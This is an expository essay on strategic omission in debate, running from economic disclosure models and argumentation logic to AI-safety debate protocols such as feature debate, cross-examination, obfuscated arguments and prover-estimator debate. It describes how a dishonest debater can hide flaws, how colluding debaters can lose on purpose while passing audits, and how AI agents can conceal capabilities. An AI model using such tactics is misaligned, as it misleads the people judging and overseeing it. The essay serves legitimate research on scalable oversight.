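The strategic judge's estimate for silent debaters is right on average but wrong for individual ones. At q = 0.5, a debater who hides evidence that his case is worth 0.1 gets an estimate of 0.414. A debater who has no evidence gets the same estimate, although such debaters' cases are worth 0.5 on average. The judge's suspicion of silence therefore reduces misleading omission without eliminating it, and it also lowers her estimates for debaters who have nothing to hide.

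The judge in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment was credulous in this sense. They had trained it on randomly chosen pixels, so it treated a liar's selection as if it were random too. A judge trained on pixels that players had chosen could have learned to draw inferences from the parts of the image a player avoided.

The detective can draw the same kind of inference about the twin if she has thought to wonder where he was. Suppose she considers it equally likely that he was in Amsterdam and that he was away, and believes there is an 80% chance that the suspect can prove which. The suspect would present proof that his brother was in Amsterdam, since that supports his alibi, but would withhold proof that his brother was away. He is therefore certain to be silent if the twin was away, and has only a 20% chance of being silent if the twin was in Amsterdam. When he says nothing, the probability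 that the twin was in Amsterdam falls from one half to one sixth, so she may reject the alibi without ever learning about Venice.

### What the judge has to be able to list

In each of these calculations, the judge starts with a list of possibilities. She knows that the case has a strength between 0 and 1, or that the twin was either in Amsterdam or away, and she works out which debaters would have spoken. The detective in the awareness logic has no such list, so if she has never thought about the twin's movements, she doesn't notice that the suspect has said nothing about them.

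The economic judge and the logician's judge therefore differ in more than their willingness to be suspicious. However shrewd she is, a detective who lacks f can't calculate how likely the suspect would be to reveal it. If she already has f, she knows the alibi fails without having to infer it from his silence.

A judge who suspects that something is missing, without knowing what, is somewhere in between. Schwarzentruber and colleagues represented her suspicion with a placeholder, an unknown argument that might attack c. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the suspect holds such an argument. He will keep quiet about it if he does, and he has nothing to say if he doesn't. She expects silence in both cases, so his silence should leave her estimate at 20%.

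The suspect's silence about the twin's whereabouts was informative because the detective could imagine proof that the twin was in Amsterdam, and a suspect who had that proof would have offered it. But nobody can prove that an alibi has no flaws of a kind she has never imagined, so she has to estimate that risk from other sources, such as how often similar alibis have failed.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, brought unawareness into the economic theory. A standard game tree shows every move anyone could make, and every player knows the whole tree. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper instead use a family of trees. The largest contains everything that is really possible, and smaller ones, with some branches missing, represent the game as a less aware player sees it. The detective's tree would have no branch on which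 the suspect mentions Venice. If he mentions it, she moves to a larger tree.

Heifetz and colleagues also avoid the usual assumption of equilibrium, in which each player correctly anticipates how the others will play, perhaps from long experience. A player who discovers new moves during the game can't have had that experience. They instead eliminate unreasonable strategies in rounds. In each round, a strategy survives only if it is a best response to some belief that gives every remaining strategy of the other players a nonzero chance. They call the result prudent rationalizability.

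They show that verifiable information unravels under this rule when everyone is aware of everything, but unravelling may fail when somebody is unaware. To use an example that is not theirs, suppose a judge is rating a drug and the debater wants a high rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drug's effectiveness is 0.8 and its safety in combination with other drugs is 0.1. The proper rating is the average, 0.45. The debater can prove both figures, the judge knows he has all the trial data, and he has already told her about the effectiveness.

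| The judge | How she treats silence about drug combinations | The rating he can get |
|---|---|---|
| Aware and strategic | As the worst case, 0 | 0.45, by revealing the second figure |
| Aware but credulous | As the average, 0.5 | 0.65, by staying silent |
| Unaware | She doesn't notice it, and rates effectiveness alone | 0.8, by staying silent |

In the last row, being suspicious about effectiveness doesn't help the judge, because the debater discloses effectiveness in full and, as far as she can tell, that is everything. Advice to be more sceptical would help the judge in the second row, but the judge in the third first needs to learn that drugs can interact.

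A debater can teach her this by accident. If he tells her vaguely that interactions with other drugs are rare, she becomes aware of the subject, notices that he hasn't given a figure, and can apply the unravelling argument to it. In the approach of Heifetz and colleagues, a player who learns of a new possibility from someone else asks why that person raised it. A debater with something to hide therefore does best to avoid the whole subject, while one whose drug is exceptionally safe in combination has good reason to raise it.

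Without their requirement of caution, a player might tell an opponent about a move he would hate her to make, because he is certain she won't make it. Prudent rationalizability rules this out. Similar caution would stop the murder suspect from mentioning Venice alongside the job alibi, since he may still need the twin alibi.

### How far people follow the reasoning

The full unravelling argument takes many steps, and a real judge may stop early. In the numerical example without Dye's uncertainty, a judge who corrects her reading of silence once arrives at 0.25, and one who corrects it twice arrives at 0.125. A debater who knows where she will stop can safely hide any evidence weaker than that value.

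The judge's task is easier in Dye's model because she is unsure whether the debater has evidence. At q = 0.5, one correction moves her answer from 0.5 to 0.417, almost exactly the right answer of 0.414. At q = 0.9, one correction gives 0.295 and a second gives 0.244, while the right answer is 0.240. The judge needs the most corrections when she is sure that the debater has evidence, which is also when credulity harms her most.

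Prudent rationalizability proceeds in rounds of reasoning, so it predicts what people will do if they stop after any given round. According to Heifetz and colleagues, Li and Schipper used these predictions to estimate how many rounds participants went through in laboratory disclosure games. These estimates are only partial because the same choice can be consistent with several different numbers of rounds.

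Heifetz and colleagues consider full unravelling somewhat unrealistic. They report that Li and Schipper also ran disclosure games in which some participants were unaware of part of what the others could disclose, and found some support for the prediction that information then stays hidden. These were simple games rather than debates, so we can't infer from them how often a judge would overlook a missing argument in a long exchange about medicine or law.

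## When an opponent or a rule forces disclosure

The judge who overrated the drug had never thought about interactions between drugs. A second debater who wants a low rating can correct her by revealing the safety figure the first left out. The judge then learns both that interactions matter and how bad they are.

The second debater will present the missing evidence only if he has it, gains from presenting it and has enough time. The rules of the debate can affect all three conditions.

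### Two informed debaters and a credulous judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which the RAND Journal of Economics published in 1986, asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who want to influence her. If she hears from only one such person, she has to be sophisticated enough to draw the right conclusion from silence, as in the unravelling argument. If she hears from two who are fully informed and want opposite verdicts, even an unsophisticated judge can learn what she needs. The reasoning takes four steps:

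1. Suppose the debaters stop talking when the judge's verdict differs from the one that all the evidence supports.
2. Since they want opposite things, one of them would prefer the verdict that all the evidence supports.
3. He holds all the evidence and can present it.
4. He therefore had a reason to keep talking, so the debate would not have stopped there.

The same argument applies to an attack graph. Suppose a prosecutor also holds all six arguments in the murder case. The suspect prefers "in" to "undecided" and "undecided" to "out" for the claim of innocence, and the prosecutor has the reverse order. If the suspect reveals only c, the twin alibi, the prosecutor adds f, the trip to Venice. Whichever side prefers the pooled verdict can present all its arguments, which gives the detective the pooled graph whatever the other side reveals. Omissions therefore can't mislead her, even though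 she never asks why anyone was silent.

Only the debater who would lose because of an omission needs to be well informed. If the prosecutor knows about the firing (e) but not the trip to Venice, he can defeat the butcher alibi but not the twin alibi, so the suspect wins with c.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) gives a current version of the result. A receiver chooses between two actions, one of which is right when the state of the world is above zero and the other when it is below. Each sender wants a different action, and either can prove the exact state at no cost. The receiver chooses correctly in every equilibrium, because if she might choose wrongly, the sender whom the truth favours could prove the state and force the right choice. But with only one sender, that sender may sometimes get his preferred action in states where it is slightly wrong.

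Competition is less reliable when these assumptions fail. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) cites earlier work finding that the effect of adding senders depends on what information they can provide. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that debaters can still choose among true claims even when the verdict is correct.

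### Feature debate

In the economic models, either side can prove everything at once, but real debaters have limited time. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* studies what happens when each debater can make only N arguments. In their model, feature debate, a world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of these features. Kovařík and Carey took the idea from Irving and colleagues' digit game, where the features are pixels.

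1. Both debaters see every feature. They give their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing the value of one feature until each has revealed N. A random draw decides who starts.
3. The judge forms an estimate f̂, the average value of the right answer given the features she has seen.
4. Debater 1 scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2 scores the negative of this. Whoever is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

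Debaters can reveal only the true values of features. Kovařík and Carey justify this by letting the judge check one feature, so that a debater gains nothing by lying when the opponent can point out the lie. The judge knows how likely each combination of features is, but she treats the features she sees as if nobody had selected them. She is credulous in the same sense as the judge in the digit game.

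Unless the two answers are equal, one debater wants the final estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low. Let L be the final estimate under best play when the debater who wants it high goes first, and H the final estimate when the debater who wants it low goes first. Going second is never a disadvantage here, so L ≤ H. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H. The largest possible error under optimal play is the distance from the truth to L or H, whichever is further.

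For example, suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is on. Each switch is on with probability 0.1. In fact both are on, so the lamp is dark and the right answer is 0. Each debater may reveal one feature, and can always reveal an irrelevant one, such as the colour of the lampshade.

- If the judge sees neither switch, she gives the lamp a 0.18 chance of being lit.
- If she sees one switch, which is on, she raises this to 0.9, because the other is probably off.
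- If she sees both, she knows the lamp is dark.

When the debater pushing up goes first, he can do no better than reveal something irrelevant, because if he revealed a switch, his opponent would reveal the other one. After he reveals something irrelevant, his opponent does the same, and L is 0.18. When he goes second, he can make sure that the judge sees exactly one switch, so H is 0.9. Any answer from 0.18 to 0.9 is optimal, and the correct answer is outside that range.

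If the question depends on at most N features, this can't happen. Either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, so L and H both equal the truth, and the truth is the only optimal answer. With two arguments each, the debaters in the lamp example would have to answer 0. As in Milgrom and Roberts's argument, it is enough for one debater to have the motive and the means to tell the judge everything relevant.

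### One argument too few

The guarantee can fail completely when the question depends on one more feature than a debater can reveal. For example, the features could be three bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, with each debater allowed to reveal two. The question is whether the number of ones is odd, and the right answer is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not.

As long as one bit is hidden, the total is equally likely to be odd or even, so the judge's estimate is exactly one half. An honest debater can reveal two bits. His opponent then uses both of his own turns on irrelevant features, and the estimate stays at one half. Suppose the truth is 1, the honest debater answers 1, and his opponent answers ½. The honest debater scores 0 − ½ = −½ and loses.

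Both debaters therefore do best to answer ½, although both know the truth, and the error is 0.5 in every possible world. Their four combined turns would have been enough to reveal all three bits, so the problem is that neither debater can reveal them all without the other's help.

Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' scores a great deal. In the lamp example, reversing the order changes the judge's estimate from 0.18 to 0.9. But a debate can pass this check and still fail to track the truth. With three fair bits, the judge's estimate stays at one half in either order.

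Some questions also favour one side. Suppose a machine works only if all three of its parts work, and each part works with probability 0.1. In fact, all three work. An honest debater with two turns can show two working parts, but the judge still gives the machine only a 0.1 chance of working. The opponent only has to avoid mentioning the third part. The judge's error is 0.9, and Kovařík and Carey construct a version in which it reaches 1.

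A debater can also use up the other side's turns. In another of their examples, the debater reveals an unlikely problem, and his opponent has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. If the fix has several parts, the honest side may need several turns to answer a single misleading argument.

Debate works better when each argument is independent evidence for or against the answer, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater then presents his N strongest arguments, the order doesn't matter, and the judge's error depends on how much evidence each side had to leave out. If the amounts are equal, they cancel. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, one side has six arguments that each double the odds in its favour, and the other side has two equally strong ones. If each side presents two arguments, the judge stays at even odds, though hearing all eight would move her to 16 to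 1 in favour of the first side.

In this case, if the debaters present their strongest arguments first, the judge can put a limit on the effect of the withheld arguments without knowing what they are. Each side's last argument only doubled the odds, so none of the remaining ones can do more than that. If she knows that there are eight arguments in total, the four she hasn't heard can change the odds by a factor of at most 16, which is exactly what they would have done. She also needs to know that the arguments' effects on the odds simply multiply.

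Arguments in an attack graph don't add up like this. Kovařík and Carey consider Dung's frameworks less relevant to their aims, partly because the frameworks take arguments and attacks as given. Feature debate connects each argument to a fact about the world, so Kovařík and Carey can measure the judge's error against the truth rather than a pooled verdict. But the murder case shows that having too few turns also causes trouble on an attack graph.

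### A prosecutor with one reply

The detective holds a and b, and the suspect reveals both alibis, c and d. The prosecutor holds e, which defeats the butcher alibi, and f, which defeats the twin alibi.

| The prosecutor reveals | The detective's label for a, the claim of innocence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | undecided |
| e (the firing) | in |
| f (Venice) | in |
| e and f | out |

If the prosecutor may reveal both arguments, he gets the pooled verdict. If he may reveal only one, either choice clears the suspect, as it did when a fair suspect had room for only one more argument, so his best move is to say nothing. An honest prosecutor who wants the pooled verdict would also say nothing, since "undecided" is the closest he can get to it. By the definition used here, he would be withholding.

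An opponent therefore doesn't remove the difficulty if the same limit applies to him. The number of arguments he needs depends on how many he has to answer. If the suspect speaks first and each side may present one argument, the prosecutor can answer either alibi, and the detective reaches the pooled verdict. If the prosecutor has to speak first, the suspect presents whichever alibi the prosecutor hasn't rebutted. If the suspect may present two alibis, the prosecutor needs two replies.

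Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, avoids this by allowing a player to present several arguments in one turn. In one example, which has the same structure as the prosecutor's problem, a single new argument rescues two of the opponent's earlier attacks, and the player has a decisive answer to each attack. If she may present only one answer, she loses, even though she would win if everyone revealed everything.

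### Choosing the rules of a short debate

If a debate has to be short, its organizers can still choose who speaks and how the judge interprets what she hears. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) look for the rules that lead to the fewest wrong verdicts. In their model, a question has five aspects, each of which supports one of two debaters, and the judge wants to rule for the debater supported by at least three. Both debaters know all five aspects, but the judge knows none. A debater can reveal only aspects that favour him and can't lie about them, and the judge has time to hear only two arguments.

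The aspects can turn out in 32 ways. Glazer and Rubinstein count those in which the judge rules for the wrong side, and they treat a coin toss as half a mistake.

| Format | A best rule | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 alone presents two arguments | He wins if both are from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or if they are 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Each presents one argument at the same time | Debater 2 wins if his aspect is next to debater 1's, with the five arranged in a circle | 5 |
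| Debater 1 presents one argument, then debater 2 replies | Debater 2 wins only with certain replies | 3 |

In the first format, a judge who took the arguments at face value and accepted any two favourable aspects would be wrong in all ten cases where debater 1 has exactly two. The best rule accepts only four of those ten pairs. It never harms a debater who deserves to win, because anyone with three favourable aspects must have two in the same group.

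In the third format, the best rule specifies which replies count:

| Debater 1 reveals aspect | Debater 2 wins only by revealing aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose debater 1 has only aspects 1 and 4. If he reveals either, debater 2 replies with aspect 2 and wins, as he should. The rule fails when debater 1 has only 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, because he can reveal an aspect that his opponent can't answer. It also fails when he has 1, 3 and 5, because his opponent can answer each one.

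Under this rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 counts as an answer to the other, so whichever is raised first wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has this feature, though it looks unreasonable because all five aspects are equally important and none carries information about another.

This is because the judge also learns from the replies that debater 2 didn't choose. If he answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, she concludes that he couldn't reveal aspect 2. The rule specifies in advance which replies count, so she knows which missing reply to interpret and can learn about more aspects than she has time to hear.

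Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that people already reason in this way. They asked 38 students to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by citing an improvement in one of Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opening evidence was about Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In a question about television schedules, 69% of 58 students thought that Tuesday's programmes were better countered with Wednesday's than with Thursday's. The results fit the idea that people interpret a distant reply as an admission that the nearer case doesn't support the speaker. But the students may just have found similar examples more persuasive, and the researchers call for more experiments.

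The judge doesn't have to commit herself to the rule in advance. If both debaters expect her to follow it and play accordingly, she does best by following it. For example, when debater 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, the judge calculates a 75% chance that debater 1 deserves to win. But the same game has another equilibrium, in which each debater simply reveals the next aspect in his favour and the judge makes seven mistakes. Announcing the better rule beforehand can help the debaters and the judge settle on it.

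Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a rule that never makes mistakes. Debater 1 claims, without proof, that three particular aspects favour him, and debater 2 wins only if he can show that one of them favours him instead. If debater 1 has three favourable aspects, he names those. Otherwise, he has to include a false claim that debater 2 can refute. Glazer and Rubinstein set this rule aside to study arguments and counterarguments, but it is closer to AI debate than their main model is. As in Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, one debater makes a large claim and the other can test any part of it, so a single piece of evidence decides the debate.

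### When hiding an argument cannot help

Rules of this kind require the organizers to know the possible arguments in advance. For the usual attack graph, we can instead ask when a debater has no reason to hide anything. A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by departing from full disclosure, whatever the others do. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (2009), Iyad Rahwan, Kate Larson and Fernando Tohmé studied a procedure in which participants submit arguments and the judge applies the grounded labelling. Each participant wants one argument, his goal, to be labelled *in*.

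Hiding arguments can't help a debater if none of his arguments attacks his goal directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a chain of attacks with an odd number of steps. For example, if e attacks d, d attacks b, and b attacks the goal a, the chain has three steps, so e indirectly attacks a. A chain with an even number of steps supports the goal, as when d attacks b and b attacks a.

To see why the condition works, suppose his goal is in and he adds an argument x that satisfies the condition. The goal depends on its defenders, which are an even number of steps away from it. If x attacked one of them, x would be an odd number of steps from the goal, which the condition rules out. So no defender gains a new attacker. The defenders that were in stay in, and so does the goal, so he can reveal x without risk.

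The suspect doesn't meet this condition, since e and f both count against his innocence. The prosecutor, whose goal is to have b in, doesn't meet it either. e helps him by attacking d, which attacks b, but the two alibis also attack each other. This creates a second chain, from e to d to c to b, which has three steps and is why revealing e alone can hurt him. If the alibis didn't conflict, he would meet the condition and could never do worse by presenting e, even with only one reply.

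The condition is of limited use for designing a debate, because it restricts what information the debaters have rather than what they may do. It also excludes the most worrying case, in which a debater knows of a flaw in his own answer.

A designer can change the rewards instead. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI agents that can conceal their capabilities but can't fake ones they lack, so capabilities work like verifiable evidence. In one of their mechanisms, the designer scores each agent's report against the others' reports, and large enough rewards make honesty optimal. But the designer must know what each type of agent would believe about the others. The paper's applications also concern what agents do rather than what they argue before a judge.

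### Cross-examination

An opponent who doesn't know the withheld argument may still be able to ask for it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how researchers at OpenAI developed a rule for this in 2019. In their experiments, two people who understood a tricky physics problem debated it in front of a judge who didn't, with one defending the right answer and the other a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

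In the early debates, which had few rules, the dishonest debater often ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. He might also break the problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this breakdown tended to do badly. The researchers therefore had both debaters present their own cases at the same time before either attacked the other's.

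They also found that a dishonest debater could exploit vague wording by claiming to have meant whatever suited him at that moment. They addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question copies of his opponent taken from the moment when the opponent made a particular statement. The copies can't communicate with each other, and the debater can quote their answers to the judge. People can only approximate this, for example by debating in teams of two, but developers can copy an AI system.

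If the opponent had a definite meaning in mind, the copies agree on it, and the honest debater can look for the flaw. If the opponent was planning to choose a meaning later, the copies are likely to contradict each other.

In the murder case, suppose the prosecutor has never heard of the trip to Venice but wonders where the twin was. He asks one copy of the suspect where the twin spent the evening and another copy when he last saw the twin. The suspect may admit the trip, in which case the detective learns f. If he lies without preparing a story, the answers may conflict. If he has prepared one, he commits himself to details that the prosecutor can check. The prosecutor therefore only needs to know what to ask about, not the missing argument itself.

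According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. The judge could never read such a proof, but the copies can answer questions about small parts of it, and she can check that their answers are consistent. The researchers report only that the rule seemed to help in practice.

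The rule also gives debaters a new way to be selective. A debater may ask his question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, so an opponent who gives one careless answer and nine good ones may look evasive.

Barnes and colleagues also tell the judge how to interpret silence. After each round, a debater may concede an objection or challenge it. If the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume that she would probably have accepted each one, and that the remaining claims face no obvious objections she would have accepted. Under the second assumption, an opponent's silence counts in a claim's favour. This is sensible if the opponent would have found any serious flaw, but not if he can tell that an argument is wrong but can't locate the error.

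### Debaters who help each other

All of these methods assume that the opponent wants to win. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) describe what can happen if he doesn't, using the earlier example of the accused man whose alibi undermined his story about a stolen identity card. He gave the alibi only because the prosecutor had claimed that nobody else was near the scene. If he had bribed the prosecutor to leave out that claim, he would not have needed the alibi, and his lie about the card would not have been exposed. The prosecutor can therefore protect a lie without hiding any proof that it is false, by leaving out a claim that would lead the accused to reveal it.

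In AI debate, the zero-sum reward should discourage debaters from agreeing to keep quiet about each other's mistakes. Kovařík and Carey warn that other rewards can encourage this, for example if both debaters receive a positive reward whenever both answers seem good.

Maher proposes auditing the debate afterwards, by setting a standard that players must follow and testing whether they did. The standard must never require an honest player to pass up a better chance of winning. One obvious standard is that a player may not stop arguing while she still has a move that achieves her aim. This would catch a bribed prosecutor who stopped arguing, but the auditor would have to know which arguments the prosecutor held.

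A corrupt player can also lose on purpose while appearing to try. In Maher's first example, the opponent has a good attack on the claim and a good answer to the expected reply. She presents the attack together with an unnecessary argument that defeats her own answer. After the reply, she has no useful move left and loses without breaking the rule against giving up.

Maher therefore adds a second standard, which forbids players to include any argument that they don't need to achieve their aim on that turn. Maher proves that this rule doesn't disadvantage an honest player, since for every move with unnecessary arguments there is a move without them that does at least as well. The standard shouldn't demand the smallest possible number of arguments, because a player may have a choice between one argument that is easy to defeat and two that together are safer.

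The second standard makes collusion harder to disguise. Under the grounded labelling, an honest player has to solve one or more NP problems each turn, while colluding players have to find a sequence of moves in which the intended player loses and all the loser's moves would pass an audit. Most theorists believe this is a harder kind of problem. Maher calls the difference resistance to collusion. Like the earlier result on finding a winning selection, this result concerns the hardest cases, so colluders in a small debate might have no trouble.

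No standard can detect every case of collusion. In Maher's last example, the opponent can attack the main claim with either of two arguments. One wins and the other loses, depending on what the other player holds. An honest opponent can't tell which is which, so a fair standard has to permit both. A colluding opponent knows which one loses and can choose it, and her play looks the same as an honest player's unlucky choice.

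## Withholding a flaw and failing to find it

An opponent who says nothing about a flaw may be colluding or may have missed it. In the models discussed so far, a participant can miss a flaw only by lacking one of the relevant arguments, because anyone who holds two arguments sees at once whether one attacks the other. But a participant may hold both and fail to connect them, and some arguments are so long that nobody in the debate can find the mistake.

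### Holding both arguments and missing the attack

In *Multi-Agent Abstract Argumentation Frameworks With Incomplete Knowledge of Attacks* (2021), Herzig and Yuste Ginel reverse the usual set-up. Their agents all share the same arguments, but each agent knows only some of the attacks between those arguments. An agent may miss an attack because it depends on an unstated premise, or because she doesn't reason well enough to see it.

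Without the twin, the murder case leaves a (the suspect is innocent), b (the witnesses), d (his job at the butcher's) and e (the firing). Suppose the detective has read that a Mr Visser fired the suspect a week earlier, but doesn't realize that Visser is the butcher. She then has both d and e but doesn't see that e defeats d.

| View | Attacks it contains |
|---|---|
| The full graph | b on a, d on b, e on d |
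| What the suspect knows | b on a, d on b, e on d |
| What the detective knows | b on a, d on b |
| What the suspect knows that the detective knows | b on a, d on b |

Herzig and Yuste Ginel also include a public view, which contains the attacks that are common knowledge. Every view contains only real attacks, so an agent may be unaware of an attack but never believes in one that doesn't exist. If one agent knows that another knows of an attack, then both know of it.

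As far as the detective can tell, nothing attacks d. So d is in, b is out and a is in, and she accepts his innocence. On the full graph, e puts d out, which puts b in and a out. (Herzig and Yuste Ginel use a different rule for verdicts, the stable extension, but it gives the same results here.)

The suspect can even be the one to bring up Visser and appear candid, because he discloses the fact and withholds only the connection. The earlier test for a misleading omission doesn't detect this because it compares the arguments the judge holds with the pooled arguments, and here the two sets are identical. To fix the test, we have to compare the verdict based on the attacks the judge knows with the verdict based on all the attacks anyone knows.

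In this framework, agents argue by announcing attacks they know, and each announcement adds the attack to everyone's view. If a prosecutor points out that Visser is the butcher, the detective changes her verdict. A debater who knows what the opponent knows can avoid attacks the opponent can answer. In Herzig and Yuste Ginel's example, an agent wants the public to reject the claim that everybody should wear a surgical mask, although the agent's own view supports it. The agent could object that there aren't enough surgical masks, but it knows the opponent can reply that home-made masks will do. It objects instead that surgical masks don't protect the wearer. The agent knows the answer, that the masks protect other people, but doesn't know of anyone else who could give it.

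The agent can't be sure that this will work. If an attack is missing from the agent's picture of the opponent, the opponent may not know about it, or the agent may have no idea whether the opponent does. The basic framework doesn't distinguish these cases. Herzig and Yuste Ginel sketch an extension that does, using possible worlds in which the attacks differ.

In that extension, the detective can consider a world where e attacks d and the suspect knows it, so she can suspect him of hiding a connection that she hasn't made. In the awareness logic, she could never suspect him of hiding an argument she lacked. With six arguments, there are only 30 possible connections (ordered pairs of different arguments), and she can ask about any of them.

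### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Barnes and Christiano described a harder problem in *Debate update* (2020), based on experiments in which people debated physics questions. They reported that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so the argument must contain a mistake, but neither knows which step contains it.

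Their example is RSA-2048, a number too large for known methods to factor in any reasonable time. The honest debater presents a quick test showing that it isn't prime, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the proof of the test must contain an error, though he can't say where.

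Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since the honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. In their recipe for such an argument, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on, without needing to know which of his subclaims are false.

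Failing to find a flaw isn't withholding it, because a debater can withhold only what he knows. The dishonest debater hides his belief that his answer is wrong, but his opponent has already told the judge that it is. If both debaters revealed everything they knew, the judge would still have a long argument and an objection that doesn't identify the flawed step.

One debater tells the judge that the argument is sound, and the other says that it contains a mistake he can't locate. The judge may hear this same exchange in three different situations.

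| Situation | Who knows where the flaw is | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A debater withholds a flaw in his own argument | That debater | A question or reward that gets him to reveal it |
| The argument is obfuscated | Nobody | A longer search, or different rules of debate |
| The argument is sound, and the objector is wrong or lying | There is no flaw | Nothing |

Spot checks barely help a judge who is looking for a single flaw in a long argument. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that every step is correct and that exactly one is wrong. She checks ten steps at random and finds no mistake. She had a 99% chance of finding none even if the argument was flawed, so her confidence in the argument rises only from 50% to 50.3%.

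The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped had around 30 claims when they had expanded less than half of it. If a full argument has 60 claims, all of which must hold, and the judge is 99% sure of each independently, she should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

Barnes and Christiano's debate rules already included cross-examination, but questioning a debater can't reveal where a mistake is if he doesn't know. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only when many steps are wrong.

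### Why epistemic logic leaves this out

In standard epistemic logic, mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so each participant knows every theorem and every consequence of what she knows. This is called logical omniscience. It implies that anyone who knows the digits of RSA-2048 and the rules of arithmetic also knows its factors. Awareness sets don't solve this problem, because both debaters have thought of the claim that RSA-2048 has a factor below X.

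Herzig and Yuste Ginel partly relax the assumption by treating each attack as a separate fact that an agent may or may not know, so the detective can miss the link between Visser and the butcher. But the framework still computes the verdict from all the attacks in a view, however many there are.

A modeller could represent an obfuscated argument in a similar way, with 1,000 worlds that each put the mistake in a different step. Both debaters would then know that there is a mistake but not where it is. But in this model, they could learn its location only from new evidence, as with the twin's whereabouts. For RSA-2048, they need more computing time, not new evidence. The model doesn't include computing time, so it can't represent a debater who would find the mistake with a faster computer, or a judge who has time to check ten steps but not 1,000.

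### Writing the argument out in full

Complexity theory measures the effort needed to find a flaw. In doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 scheme by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater needs only polynomial time. The scheme avoids obfuscation by having one debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent goes through the argument and points to a wrong step, and the judge examines only that step. An opponent with about as much time as it took to produce the argument can check all of it, and so can find any flaw.

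The judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If an AI system drafts a legal contract, for example, a person has to assess only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. But the debaters have more work to do, because one of them has to write down a complete argument, which the original proposal didn't require.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge needs to read. One debater writes down every intermediate result of a calculation, and the opponent points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step the opponent chose and three more to check it. They prove that, for every problem efficient debates can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's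 size. But they assume all-powerful debaters, so the opponent always finds the faulty step. They leave open whether the result holds when debaters have limited computing power.

### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, is designed to handle obfuscation without requiring a full written argument. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each of her claims is to be true, without having to find her mistake. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the corrected version.

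1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. She receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more probability he gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into subclaims, whose answers together determine the answer to the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
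4. If the new probability differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference and he loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they go back to step 2 with Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, the human judge settles the last one, and her answer takes the place of the new probability in step 4.

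The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so an honest Alice who loses points early can win them back when Bob contradicts himself or the judge decides.

Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. Exactly one does, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose the range with the factor and would succeed one time in ten. Under the new rules, he says that exactly one range contains a factor and gives each range a 0.9 chance of containing none. This is consistent with his first estimate, that the number has no chance of being prime.

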